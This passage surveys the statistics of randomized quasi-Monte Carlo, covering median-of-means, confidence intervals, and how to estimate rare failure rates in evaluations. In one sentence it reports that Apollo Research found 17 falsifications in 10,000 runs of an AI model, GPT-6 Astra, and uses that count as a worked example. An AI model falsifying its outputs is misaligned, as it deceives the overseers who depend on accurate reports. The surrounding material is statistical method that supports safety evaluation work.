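Pan (2024), in *Automatic optimal-rate convergence of randomized nets using median-of-means*, proves that the median doesn't require this choice. Suppose we can differentiate f up to α times in each input, in any combination, and all the resulting derivatives are continuous. If r is at least log₂ n, the median of 2r − 1 replicates has a root mean squared error of order n^(−α−1/2+ε) for any ε > 0. No method can do much better for such functions. With 1,024 points per replicate, this requires at least 19 replicates, or 19,456 function evaluations. The user doesn't have to specify α, so the same replicates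 can serve several functions of different smoothness.

The table lists the rates and their premises. It leaves out constants, which may be large and generally depend on f.

| Estimate | What f must satisfy | Error | Replicates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Finite variance | n^(−1/2) | None |
| Unrandomized net | Finite Hardy–Krause variation | n^(−1+ε) | None |
| Average of scrambled nets | Continuous mixed derivatives of order 1 | n^(−3/2+ε) | One or more |
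| Median of scrambled nets | Continuous mixed derivatives up to order α | n^(−α−1/2+ε) | 2r − 1, with r at least log₂ n |
| Median of scrambled nets | Analytic | n^(−c ln(n)/s), c < 0.21 | 2r − 1, with r of order (log₂ n)² |

Pan's result also covers rougher functions, for which the improvement over plain Monte Carlo is smaller. If f has no derivatives but its changes over short distances shrink like the distance to the power λ, with λ between 0 and 1, the error in one dimension is of order n^(−λ−1/2+ε). All the theorems assume that f is continuous.

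Pan shows that the method keeps the same rate without a well-designed net, when coin flips determine every entry of the matrices that generate the points. This can produce very bad replicates, especially when n is small, but these are rare enough that the median removes them. Goda and L'Ecuyer (2022) had already used the same idea with lattices, another family of evenly spaced points. According to Pan and Owen, Goda and L'Ecuyer choose the lattices at random and take the median of the estimates, which gives the best possible rates for the classes of functions they study and avoids a complicated search for good parameters.

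### Many inputs

The constants in these results can grow quickly with the number of inputs. *Dimension-independent convergence rates of randomized nets using median-of-means* (Pan, 2025) gives conditions under which they don't. Pan splits f into components, one for each subset of the inputs, which capture the effect that those inputs have only in combination. He measures the size of each component, including its derivatives, relative to the largest. Suppose each input has a weight, and the weights shrink fast enough from one input to the next. If each component's relative size is at most the product of its inputs' weights, the error bound does not depend on the number of inputs. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−r) for the median of 2r − 1 replicates.

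Pan tested this on functions of 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs, in which the weight of input j was j^(−2), j^(−3) or j^(−4). With j^(−2), the thousandth input has a millionth of the weight of the first. He used 19 replicates of up to 65,536 points. For a given set of weights, the errors were similar whatever the number of inputs. They fell roughly as n^(−3/2) for j^(−2) and n^(−2) for j^(−3), as the theory predicts. For j^(−4), the theory predicts almost n^(−5/2), but the observed rate was only slightly better than n^(−2), which Pan attributes to the limited sample sizes.

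The average of the same 19 replicates was less accurate than the median in most tests. It also did better than its n^(−3/2) guarantee when the weights fell quickly, because nearly every replicate is good and a set of 19 often contains no outlier. The completely random matrices, which have the better theoretical rate with many inputs, did consistently worse than the scrambled nets.

Pan's bound shows that for any fixed function f, most random draws of the points give a small error. Earlier work on median rules proved a stronger kind of guarantee, that a single draw is likely to give a small error for every function in a class at once. Its error bound shrinks more slowly, at a rate close to n^(−α) instead of n^(−α−1/2), and for scrambled nets it requires stricter conditions on the weights.

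### Two different guarantees for the median

There are two ways to bound the error of a median of RQMC replicates, and they can give very different answers.

One is the general median-of-means theorem, with replicates as blocks. It holds however rough f is, as long as a replicate's standard deviation, τ, is finite. The lemma of Devroye and colleagues guarantees that the median of 11 replicates is within 2.6τ of μ with probability at least 95%. *Mean estimation for randomized quasi Monte Carlo method* (Gobet, Lerasle and Métivier, 2022) similarly uses median-of-means to make RQMC estimates robust. As before, Chebyshev's inequality gives the plain average a tighter bound at 95% confidence, 1.35τ for the same 11 replicates.

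For smooth functions this bound is also far too loose, because τ includes the rare bad scrambles and so shrinks no faster than about n^(−3/2). For f(x) = x and 1,024 points, 2.6τ is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, while the true error of the median is almost always below 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

The theorems for smooth functions give stronger guarantees because their proofs handle bad scrambles separately. They first bound the probability of a bad scramble, then apply Chebyshev's inequality to the remaining replicates, whose variance is much smaller than τ². The final step, counting how many replicates would have to be bad, is the same as in the general proof.

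But to compute an error bound from such a theorem, we need to know a great deal about f. The one-dimensional theorem in Pan and Owen requires constants A and α, with α below 2, such that the jth derivative of f at 1/2 is at most Aα^j j! for every j. We can find them for x·exp(x) because its jth derivative is (x + j)·exp(x). With 11 replicates of 32,768 points, the theorem then guarantees an error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ with probability 95%. For the same number of plain Monte Carlo draws, the 95% error bound would be about 2.5 × 10⁻³. The theorem's bound is still hundreds of times larger than the error in the experiment.

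If f is the result of a simulation, nobody can write down all its derivatives. With several inputs, knowing them would not be enough to use the theorem as stated, because the proof shows only that B₁ and B₂ exist and gives no values. Pan's bounds for many inputs also require the user to know the size of derivatives. The algorithm needs none of these constants, so the median can be extremely accurate even when the user can't show that it is. Pan and Owen list this as an open problem, noting that existing confidence intervals for median-of-means have a width proportional to τ and so would not narrow to reflect the extra accuracy.

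## What the median does to a rare failure indicator

The fast rates for smooth functions don't apply to a failure indicator, because it jumps between 0 and 1. The general median-of-means theorem does apply, because it requires only a finite variance. But when failures are rare, most replicates contain none, so the median of the replicates is almost always exactly zero. For a smooth function, taking the median removes the influence of a minority of bad scrambles, but here it removes the influence of the replicates in which the model failed.

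### Why the median is zero

Let the failure region be the set of points in the unit cube at which a run fails. Its volume is p. Each of the n points in a replicate is uniformly distributed, so each lands in the region with probability p. The points depend on one another, but the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whatever the dependence. Therefore

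Pr[a replicate contains a failure] ≤ np.

If np is below 1/2, more than half of all possible replicates contain no failure and give an estimate of exactly 0. The median of the replicate distribution is then 0, and taking more replicates only makes the sample median more likely to be 0 too.

A block of n independent draws contains no failures with probability (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np), which stays above 1/2 until np reaches ln 2, about 0.69. Spacing the points evenly can lower this threshold slightly, though never below np = 1/2, because independent draws sometimes put two failures in one block and so leave more blocks empty. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 6,000, so np is 0.6. About 45% of independent blocks contain a failure, so the median of their means is 0. If the points are spread so evenly that no two can land in the failure region together, 60% of replicates contain one failure,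 and the median is 1/6,000.

Pan and Owen point out that a confidence interval for the median of the replicate distribution is easy to compute, but that users want the mean. With 25 replicates, the range from the 8th to the 18th smallest estimate contains the distribution's median about 96% of the time. If only two or three estimates are above zero, this range is the single point 0, which is correct for the median but gives no information about p.

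### The running example in 25 blocks

Suppose the evaluator divides the 25,000 runs into 25 blocks of 1,000. With p = 1 in 10,000, a block contains 0.1 failures on average, and if the runs are independent, 9.5% of blocks contain at least one. The median is above zero only if at least 13 of the 25 blocks contain a failure, which has a probability of 9 in 100 million. If the blocks are RQMC replicates, each contains a failure with probability at most np = 0.1, so the median is above zero with probability at most 1.6 in 10 million. Dividing the total number of failures by 25,000 gives an estimate of zero in only 8.2% of evaluations with independent runs.

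(An evaluator using RQMC would choose 1,024 points instead of 1,000. Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, warns that with nets designed for powers of 2, a sample of 1,000 can do worse than one of 512. The change raises np only to 0.102.)

This is consistent with the median-of-means theorem. The standard deviation of a run is 0.01, so the theorem's radius, 2σ/√m, is 6.3 in 10,000. With 25 blocks, the median is within this distance of p with probability at least 95.6%. Here the median is 0, so the error is 1 in 10,000, well within the radius. But the radius is 6.3 times the failure rate the evaluator wants to estimate, so a guess of zero made without running the model would also fall within it.

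A bound on the mean squared error has the same weakness. *Robust high-dimensional integration using medians of coarsely scrambled Sobol' sequences* (2026) proves that the mean squared error of a median is at most twice the variance of one replicate.

In the running example, this limits the root mean squared error to at most 4.5 in 10,000. The actual error is 1 in 10,000, because the median almost always returns zero. The plain average of the same runs has a smaller standard error, 0.63 in 10,000.

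Because σ is √(p(1 − p)) for an indicator, we can turn the theorem into a confidence bound by solving for p. If the median is 0, the theorem's inequality becomes

p ≤ 2√(p(1 − p)/m), which gives p ≤ 4/(m + 4).

With m = 1,000, the upper bound is 39.8 in 10,000. The exact binomial bound for 25,000 runs without a failure is 1.2 in 10,000, which is 33 times lower. An evaluator with a median of zero will usually have seen two or three failures, but the binomial bound with two failures is still only 2.5 in 10,000.

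A better theorem could narrow this gap. For independent runs, calculating the exact probability that at least 13 of 25 blocks are empty lowers the bound to 10.7 in 10,000, which is still nine times the binomial bound for no failures. The remaining factor comes from reducing 25,000 results to one median, so a better proof cannot remove it.

The evaluator could also use fewer, longer blocks. The table does this for the same 25,000 independent runs, keeping the radius at 2σ/√m.

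| Blocks | Runs per block | Expected failures per block | Chance that the median is above zero | Confidence from the theorem | Upper bound if the median is zero (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,333 | 0.83 | 60% | 31% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 31% | 46% | 8.0 |
| 11 | 2,273 | 0.23 | 1.3% | 75% | 17.6 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00001% | 96% | 39.8 |

If the blocks are long enough to contain failures, there are too few of them to give a useful confidence level. The sharper lemma of Devroye and colleagues allows 95% confidence with fewer blocks but widens the radius. With the best choice, about seven blocks, a median of zero gives an upper bound of 26 in 10,000, which is still 22 times the binomial bound.

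At slightly higher failure rates, the median can depend on how the runs are divided into blocks. Apollo Research found 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra. If we divide those runs at random into 25 blocks of 400, there is about an even chance that 13 or more blocks contain a falsification. The median is then 1/400, or 25 in 10,000. Otherwise it is 0. The overall proportion is 17 in 10,000 however we divide the runs.

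### Failures as outliers

*Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration* (2026) gives the usual reason for taking a median of RQMC replicates, which is that large outliers often dominate the error of the replicates' average. Rare failures produce such outliers. In the running example, the 9.5% of blocks that contain a failure account for 91% of the variance of a block average and all of its mean.

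For smooth functions, the outliers come from unlucky scrambles, which are about as likely to move an estimate up as down, so removing those replicates does not shift the centre of the distribution. Owen attributes the median's success to this combination of near symmetry and high kurtosis. A block average of a rare indicator also has high kurtosis, about 13 in the running example compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable, but it is far from symmetric. Its outliers are all above zero, so removing them reduces the estimate of p to zero.

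If a replicate is bad with probability q, the median of 2r − 1 replicates is bad with probability at most (4q)^r. For a smooth function, a bad replicate is one with an unlucky scramble, so a small q makes the median accurate. The same inequality applies to a rare failure indicator if we call a replicate bad when it contains a failure, but then a small q means that the median almost certainly misses every failure.

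This problem arises because an ordinary replicate of a rare indicator contains only zeros. Discontinuity alone does not cause it. *Affine matrix scrambling achieves smoothness-dependent convergence rates*, a 2025 paper, tested an unbounded function with jumps, and the median had a smaller error than the mean in every case. There, an ordinary replicate still contained information about the average.

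### How much even spacing can reduce the variance

An evaluator could keep RQMC but average the replicates instead of taking their median. The average is unbiased and counts every failure. But if each replicate is small, even spacing can hardly improve on independent draws, because the number of failures in a replicate must be a whole number.

Let K be the number of failures in a replicate. Its mean is np. For any whole number, K² is at least K, so the mean of K² is at least np, and

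Var(K) ≥ np − (np)² = np(1 − np).

For independent draws, the variance of K is np(1 − p). The ratio of the RQMC variance to the Monte Carlo variance is therefore at least

(1 − np)/(1 − p).

This limit is informative when np is below 1. With np = 0.1, the best arrangement of points reduces the variance by only 10%. The standard error of the average over all 25 replicates then falls from 0.63 in 10,000 to no less than 0.60 in 10,000. A replicate reaches the limit exactly when no two of its points can fail together.

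When np is above 1, K has the smallest variance if it takes only the two whole numbers on either side of np. That variance is θ(1 − θ), where θ is the fractional part of np. Suppose the evaluator puts all 25,000 points into one evenly spaced set, and the failure region is an interval of length 1 in 10,000 at the start of a single input's range. The interval covers two and a half of the 25,000 equal cells, so the count is always 2 or 3. The standard error is 0.2 in 10,000, less than a third of the Monte Carlo figure. Even spacing therefore helps most when all the points are in one large set, but the median needs many separate sets. With one set, the evaluator also has no replicates from which to estimate the error.

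RQMC can also be worse than independent sampling. Owen describes the gain coefficient, Γ, the largest possible ratio of RQMC variance to Monte Carlo variance. For scrambled Faure points, another kind of digital net, Γ is at most e, or about 2.7. For Sobol' points, it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although it never exceeds n. A high ratio for a rare indicator means that failures tend to cluster in the same replicates. The average number of failures per replicate is fixed, so more replicates must have none, and the median is even more likely to be zero.

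The bound we derived from a zero median also weakens, because the variance of a replicate may be Γ times larger than we assumed. With Γ = e and about 1,000 points per replicate, the bound rises from 0.4% to 1.1%.

### Commoner failures and the shape of the failure region

Once a replicate contains many failures, RQMC can be more accurate than Monte Carlo, by an amount that depends on the boundary of the failure region. The classical error bound for unrandomized nets doesn't help, because an indicator of two or more inputs usually has infinite Hardy–Krause variation unless the boundary is parallel to the axes. For this reason, Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, call unrandomized quasi-Monte Carlo unattractive for such functions. The error of scrambled nets still eventually shrinks faster than n^(−1/2),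 whatever the shape of the region.

To see how much faster, divide the cube into n equal cells, with n^(1/s) along each of the s axes, and put one random point in each. A cell entirely inside the failure region always contributes one failure, and a cell entirely outside contributes none. Only the cells that the boundary crosses add any randomness. A result that Liu (2024), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo and Owen's boundary growth condition*, takes from earlier work by He and Wang shows that there are at most about n^(1 − 1/s) of these for a boundary of finite surface area. Each adds at most 1/4 to the variance of the count, so the variance of the estimate is of order n^(1 − 1/s)/n², and the standard error is of order

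n^(−1/2 − 1/(2s)).

According to *Sensitivity estimation of conditional value at risk using randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (He, 2020), He and Wang proved in 2015 that scrambled nets achieve this rate for indicators. Convex regions satisfy the condition on the boundary, as do regions whose boundary is locally the graph of a function of limited steepness. If the integrand is an indicator multiplied by a function of finite variation, such as a cost that varies from one failure to the next, the proven rate is slower, about n^(−1/2 − 1/(4s − 2)).

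The error rate also depends on the direction of the boundary. Suppose runs fail when two inputs are both above 0.99. The failure region is a square of area 1 in 10,000 with sides parallel to the axes, and the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. If runs fail when the sum of the two inputs exceeds 1.986, the region is a triangle of about the same area, but its sloping edge cuts through cells in both directions, and the rate for indicators is n^(−3/4). *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities along the boundary* (He, 2017) uses the term "irregular dimension" for the number of axes to which the boundary is not parallel. This number replaces s in the exponent, so adding 98 inputs that don't affect failure would not change the exponent for either region.

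These theorems hold for a fixed region once n is large enough, and for a rare failure that n may be very large. If the failure region is one compact lump, its boundary crosses on the order of (np)^(1 − 1/s) cells, while the Monte Carlo variance of the count is about np. The standard error therefore shrinks by a factor of about (np)^(1/(2s)), which depends on the expected number of failures, np, rather than the number of runs. The table leaves out constants and uses 2²⁰ points (about a million).

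| Irregular dimension | Error rate | Improvement over Monte Carlo, common failures | Improvement, p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1) | 1,024 times | 10 times |
| 2 | n^(−0.75) | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 | n^(−0.6) | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | n^(−0.55) | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 64 | n^(−0.508) | 1.1 times | 1.04 times |

With an irregular dimension of 5, halving the standard error would take about 1,000 expected failures per replicate. Plain counting with 1,000 failures already has a relative error of about 3%. If the failures are spread across many small, separate pockets, the improvement is smaller, because each pocket has its own boundary and it depends on the expected number of failures per pocket.

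Bernard and colleagues meet the same obstacle with a method that locates the region without random error. They assume that a simulation's output cannot change faster than a known rate. One evaluation at the centre of a cube may then show that the whole cube fails or is safe, and they keep subdividing the uncertain cubes. This gives lower and upper bounds on p that hold with certainty if the probability of each cube is known. But the uncertain cubes lie near the boundary, and the gap between the bounds shrinks like n^(−1/(s − 1)). With three inputs, this is no faster than Monte Carlo, and with more it is slower. They prove that no deterministic method has a better rate under their assumptions.

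Smoothing the jump can help. *Confidence intervals for empirical convergence rates of randomised quasi-Monte Carlo* (Case, 2025) studied digital options, which pay a fixed sum if an average price ends above a set level, and barrier options, whose payment depends on whether the price crosses a level along the way. Both payments jump across surfaces that are not parallel to the axes, so the classical error bound is not useful here either.

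Case smoothed the jump with a method called preintegration. The program calculates the average over one input while holding the others fixed, instead of recording whether the option pays. The result has the same overall average as the original function but can be much smoother. For the digital option, this improved the exponent by about 0.5. For the barrier option, the error fell by a factor of six to nine, but the exponent hardly changed. The method requires knowing the function well enough to average over an input accurately. For a failure indicator, that means calculating a probability of failure at each point instead of observing a single outcome.

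### The cost of larger blocks

Using blocks larger than 1,000 runs solves the problem of the zero median when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If runs are independent, the median of 25 blocks has an even chance of being above zero when each block has about 6,900 runs, or 173,000 in total. A 95% chance requires about 10,700 runs per block, or 269,000 in total.

An evaluator who counts failures in those 269,000 runs will find about 27. The relative error is about 19%, and the 95% upper bound is 1.4 in 10,000. The median block will most likely contain one failure, which gives an estimate of 0.93 in 10,000. This is close to p, but the upper bound from the theorem is 5.4 in 10,000, almost four times the bound from counting.

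The theorem requires many more runs to guarantee a small relative error. If the evaluator wants to be within 10% of p with 95% confidence, the radius 2σ/√m is small enough when each block contains 400 expected failures. With 25 blocks, that is 10,000 expected failures, or 100 million runs. Counting requires about 384 expected failures, or 3.8 million runs. Much of this difference comes from the theorem's loose constant, but even with the best constants for large samples, the median requires 57% more runs than counting for the same accuracy.

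The median of whole-number counts also has a bias that more blocks can't remove. If each block has 15,000 runs, the expected number of failures is 1.5, but the most likely median is 1. As the number of blocks grows, the estimate settles at 0.67 in 10,000, a third below the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Longer blocks reduce this rounding error but require still more runs.

Choosing the block size also requires a good guess at the failure rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. If the evaluator plans for 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, blocks of 10,700 runs contain 0.11 failures on average, and the median is again almost certainly zero. The 269,000 runs would still contain 2.7 failures on average, and the evaluator could compute the binomial bound from the observed count without changing the plan.

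Despite these drawbacks, the median protects against a faulty block. If a software fault marks all 1,000 runs in one block as failures, the average over 25,000 runs rises to about 4%, while the median stays at zero. However, the median would also stay at zero if the 1,000 failures were real. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by examining the failures.

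## From an error bound to a confidence interval

An evaluator who averages RQMC replicates instead of taking their median gets an unbiased estimate of the failure rate p, but still needs a range that contains p with a stated probability. The fast-convergence theorems don't provide one, because their constants depend on properties of the function that the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator can either make a further assumption about the function or estimate the error from the spread of the replicates.

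### What the evaluator has to assume

Data alone are never enough. In 1956, the statisticians Bahadur and Savage considered families of distributions that meet three conditions, which Owen restates:

- Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
- Every number is the mean of some distribution in the family.
- A mixture of two distributions in the family also belongs to it.

They proved that if a procedure's range contains the true mean with at least 95% probability for every distribution in such a family, it also contains any other given number with at least 95% probability, so the range is valid but useless for locating the mean.

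To see why, suppose a run normally costs a few cents under one distribution. A second distribution is the same, except that one run in a billion costs a trillion dollars, which raises the mean by $1,000. An evaluation of 25,000 runs from the second distribution has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including a trillion-dollar run, so data from the two distributions almost always look alike. A range that contains the second mean 95% of the time when the data come from the second distribution must therefore contain it almost as often when they come from the first. We could raise the mean by any amount by making the extreme cost rarer and larger, so the range has to include every number. Collecting more runs doesn't help, even if the evaluator looks at the data before deciding when to stop.

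The second condition fails when there is a known limit on the values. A failure indicator always has such a limit because its mean must lie between 0 and 1. This is why an exact binomial bound can exist.

Owen describes another solution, used by the software library GAIL, in which the user supplies an upper limit on the kurtosis. This breaks the third condition because a mixture of two distributions can have a higher kurtosis than either of them. For a rare failure indicator, though, the kurtosis is about 1/p, so a limit of 10,000 would amount to assuming that p is at least about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who hopes the model is safer than that can't make this assumption.

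Knowing the shape of the failure region can give bounds that hold with certainty. Suppose runs fail exactly when every input is above some threshold, as in the earlier example with two inputs above 0.99. The indicator is then "completely monotone", and averaging it over two specially designed point sets gives an upper bound on p from one set and a lower bound from the other. For the best constructions that Owen describes, the gap between the bounds shrinks roughly like n^(−2/s), where s is the number of inputs. With six inputs, the rate is n^(−1/3), which is slower than Monte Carlo.

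### Intervals from the median and other quantiles

It is easy to get a confidence interval for the median of the replicates' distribution from the sorted replicates. Each replicate is equally likely to fall on either side of that median, so the interval's coverage follows from coin-flip probabilities. Owen objects that this is not a confidence interval for the mean, and that to get one we would need a computable bound on the distance between the median and the mean.

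Intervals based on the median-of-means theorem cover the mean, but they require an upper bound on the variance, and for smooth functions they are far wider than the median's actual error.

Pan (2025), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo confidence intervals using quantiles of randomized nets*, answers the objection about the median for certain infinitely differentiable functions. He proves that as n grows, the probability that a replicate falls below the true mean approaches 1/2 (counting exact ties as half), so the coin-flip argument applies to the mean in the limit. With nine replicates, the range from the second smallest to the second largest has a limiting coverage of at least 96.1%, the chance that nine coin flips include at least two heads and two tails. The number of replicates doesn't have to grow with n.

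The proof starts from the sum of Walsh terms, each with a random sign. Each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the signs are not all independent, because they come from the same digital shift and one sign can be the product of two others. Pan divides the sum into a main part, with the potentially largest terms, and a remainder. When coin flips determine every entry of the generating matrices, the main part has on the order of n log₂ n candidate terms. Each enters the error with probability 1/n, so about log₂ n of them do. As n grows, the probability that these terms have independent signs approaches 1, and so does the probability that the main part is larger than the remainder. A sum of terms with independent fair signs is as likely to be positive as negative.

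In his experiments, the quantile intervals worked well at ordinary sample sizes. For x³³·exp(x), an estimate from a single random point exceeds the true mean only about 10% of the time, but quantile intervals from nine replicates reached their target coverage once each replicate had 32 points. For an eight-input formula for the reach of a robot arm, 955 of 1,000 quantile intervals contained the true value, and the intervals were generally shorter than those from the other methods he compared.

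These results don't apply to a rare failure indicator. The proof fails even for functions with only a few derivatives, because too many of the important signs are products of other signs. An indicator isn't continuous, and when np is small the errors in the replicate estimates are very lopsided. In the running example, with 25 replicates of 1,000 runs and p = 1 in 10,000, about 90% of replicates contain no failures, so their estimates are too low by 1 in 10,000. Nearly all the others contain one failure, so their estimates are too high by 9 in 10,000.

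The range from the 8th to the 18th smallest of the 25 replicate estimates should have 96% coverage if errors are equally likely to be positive or negative. Here it contains p only if at least eight replicates contain a failure. That happens in 0.16% of evaluations with independent runs, and in at most 0.23% however the points within a replicate depend on one another. A replicate of a million independent runs would have 100 expected failures and nearly symmetric errors, but with that many runs the evaluator could simply count failures.

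Pan warns that symmetrically chosen quantile intervals reach their nominal coverage only when errors fall evenly on both sides, and that any imbalance lowers the coverage. He suggests that the slower but more conservative Student's t interval may be preferable when too little coverage is a serious risk.

### Student's t in simulations and with rare failures

Student's t interval is the average of the R replicates plus or minus a multiple of S/√R, where S is their standard deviation. At 95% confidence, the multiple is 2.26 for 10 replicates and 2.06 for 25. The interval is exact if the replicates are Gaussian, which RQMC replicates often aren't. Owen shows that for smooth functions with a random linear scramble, a standard condition for the average to approach a Gaussian distribution fails unless the number of replicates grows at least in proportion to the number of points.

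*Confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo estimators* (L'Ecuyer, Nakayama and colleagues, 2023) tests Student's interval and two bootstrap methods. The percentile bootstrap repeatedly draws R values with replacement from the observed replicates, averages each draw, and uses the range of the middle 95% of these averages as the interval. The bootstrap t keeps the form of Student's interval but uses the same resamples to estimate the multiple of the standard error.

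They tried each method on 2,400 cases, which combined six functions, five kinds of RQMC, four input counts (4 to 32), five replicate sizes (64 to 16,384 points) and four replicate counts (5 to 30). For each case they computed 1,000 intervals with 95% target coverage, and counted a failure if fewer than 927 contained the true mean. A method with a true coverage of 94% would fail this test less than 4% of the time.

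Student's t failed in 3 cases, the bootstrap t in 81, and the percentile bootstrap in 1,698. (Owen gives the last figure as 1,689, but the original paper's 70.75% corresponds to 1,698.) Based on these results, Owen recommends Student's t with at least 10 replicates.

He attributes its success to RQMC estimates often having high kurtosis but little skewness. An extreme replicate moves the average but also raises S, so the true mean stays about one standard error from the average, well inside the interval. If no extreme replicate appears, the interval may be very short, but it usually still contains the mean because the distribution is nearly symmetric.

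One of the six functions was an indicator that equals 1 when a scaled sum of Gaussian inputs is at least 1, which happens with probability 16%. Even the smallest replicates averaged about 10 such events, 100 times the 0.1 failures per replicate in the running example. L'Ecuyer and colleagues deliberately left out rare events, which they suggest might produce very skewed estimates without importance sampling.

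In the running example, with 25 blocks of 1,000 independent runs, we calculate that Student's interval contains p in about 91.6% of evaluations, low enough that their study would count the interval as failing. Almost all the misses are evaluations with no failures, where S is zero and the interval is the single point 0. If p is 1 in 100,000, 78% of evaluations have no failures, and coverage drops to 22%. These misses are dangerous because the whole interval lies below the true failure rate.

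In the simulations, the bootstrap t gave 21 infinitely long intervals, all for the indicator with five replicates. The method divides by each resample's standard deviation, which is zero if the resample consists of identical numbers, as can happen when replicates have equal values. This would happen often when failures are rare. If 2 of the 25 blocks contain a failure, 12% of resamples consist only of zeros, and the upper limit is infinite whenever more than 2.5% do. In the running example, about 79% of evaluations would give no finite upper limit.

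### Betting against a failure rate

Student's t relies on an approximation, whereas Jain and colleagues want intervals that are valid for any number of replicates. They assume only that the function lies between 0 and 1, which means each replicate's average, Y, does too. Their best intervals use a betting method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas published in 2024.

Imagine a gambler who wants to disprove a candidate failure rate p₀ and starts with $1. Before seeing each replicate, the gambler chooses a stake b, positive to bet that Y will be above p₀ and negative to bet that it will be below. The replicate then multiplies the gambler's money by

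1 + b(Y − p₀).

The stake must lie between −1/(1 − p₀) and 1/p₀ so that the gambler's money can't become negative. If p₀ is the true rate, the average of Y − p₀ is zero, so no strategy can make an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The 95% confidence interval consists of all candidate rates against which the gambler has not reached $20. It is valid for any betting strategy that doesn't use future data, but a good strategy makes it narrower.

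Suppose there are no failures in N single runs and the gambler always bets as much as possible on low values. Each run multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p₀), and it reaches $20 when (1 − p₀)^N = 0.05. The p₀ that solves this equation is exactly the binomial bound for zero failures, which is 1.2 in 10,000 for 25,000 runs. But a gambler who bets this way loses everything at the first failure. Jain and colleagues instead cap each stake at a fraction of the maximum and divide the money between bets on high and low values. With a cap of one half, the upper limit after 25,000 runs without a failure is about 3 in 10,000.

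With 25 replicates instead of 25,000 single runs, the gambler makes only 25 bets. If every replicate is zero, even the maximum bet excludes only failure rates above 11.3%, a bound more than 900 times the binomial bound for the same number of runs. No other method that assumes only that replicate averages lie between 0 and 1 can do better. If the failure rate were 11% and the 1,000 runs in each replicate either all failed or all passed, there would be a 5.4% chance of 25 clean replicates, so a valid 95% bound can't exclude 11%.

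### The best size for a replicate

For a general formula, Jain and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which assumes that the variance is known. If τ is the standard deviation of a replicate, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average of R replicates is within

τ√(2 ln(2/δ)/R) + ln(2/δ)/(3R)

of the true mean. The second term allows for a rare replicate with a value near 1. It doesn't depend on how accurate the replicates are, only on how many there are. At 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is 3.69, so the term is 0.049 for 25 replicates and 0.000049 for 25,000 single runs.

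The table gives both terms for 25,000 independent runs with p = 1 in 10,000. All widths are per 10,000.

| Replicates | Runs per replicate | Variance term | Second term | Total half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 250 | 100 | 1.7 | 49 | 51 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 492 | 494 |

Spacing the points evenly reduces only the variance term. With 1,000 points per replicate and np = 0.1, the best possible arrangement would lower that term from 1.7 to 1.6, while the second term would remain at 492.

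Evaluators don't know the variance, so they would have to use an empirical Bernstein interval, which estimates it from the replicates. An older version by Maurer and Pontil replaces the second term with 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(R − 1)). This term is 0.00041 for 25,000 single runs but 0.43 for 25 replicates, so with 25 replicates the upper limit is 43% even if no run fails. The version in Jain and colleagues and the betting interval both approach the width from Bennett's inequality as the number of replicates grows.

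To find the best replicate size for a fixed total of N = nR runs, they suppose that the variance of a replicate is σ²n^(−a). Here a is 1 for plain Monte Carlo, 2 for functions of finite variation and 3 for smooth functions. The half-width becomes

σ n^((1 − a)/2) √(2 ln(2/δ)/N) + n ln(2/δ)/(3N).

If a = 1, the first term doesn't depend on n, while the second grows with n, so the best replicate is a single point, and RQMC is then plain Monte Carlo. The same is true of any method that reduces the variance by a constant factor without improving the rate.

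If a is greater than 1, the best size is

n = [9(a − 1)²σ²N / (2 ln(2/δ))]^(1/(a + 1)).

The optimal number of points per replicate grows like N^(1/3) for functions of finite variation and only like N^(1/4) for smooth ones. The better RQMC works, the sooner the second term dominates and the more replicates the user needs. The resulting interval widths shrink like N^(−2/3) and N^(−3/4), respectively. Both rates are faster than the Monte Carlo rate of N^(−1/2), but much slower than the N^(−3/2) error that RQMC can achieve for a smooth function with a fixed number of replicates.

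For the running example, σ² is about 0.0001 and N is 25,000. The formula gives n = 1.5 for a = 2 and 1.9 for a = 3. Even these sizes are too large, because a replicate of two points can reduce the variance of a rare indicator by only about 0.01%. An evaluator using Bennett's inequality should therefore use single runs.

### Tests on functions with jumps

Jain and colleagues tested two functions with jumps. The first is 1 when a single input is below 1/3 and 0 otherwise. When n is a power of 2 and each of n equal cells contains one point, only the cell containing 1/3 adds randomness to the estimate, so the variance is 2/(9n²). The n that minimizes the width of Bennett's interval is 8 for a total of 1,024 evaluations, 32 for 65,536, and only 512 for 268 million. For the betting intervals, which have to allow for an unknown variance, the best n was 4 at 1,024 evaluations and 16 at 65,536.

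The comparison covered three continuous functions and one indicator of the same kind as in the coverage study, with a probability of 16%. It used 1, 2, 4 and 16 inputs and totals of 256 to 65,536 evaluations. Small replicates were best for all four functions. The best replicate size grew fastest for the indicator, and the number of inputs made almost no difference to the width of the interval.

Across all these tests, betting intervals were narrower than empirical Bernstein intervals about 92% of the time. Intervals based on the central limit theorem were narrower still in 99.6% of comparisons, but they lack the guarantee.

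Neither jump function represents a rare event, and rarity affects how much larger replicates help. When the function equals 1 below 1/3, a net of eight points has two cells entirely inside that region and five entirely outside. If the region were 1/10,000 long, no cell could fit inside it until n was at least 10,000. For smaller n, a single cell could contain the whole region, and whether its point landed there would be almost as uncertain as with independent draws.

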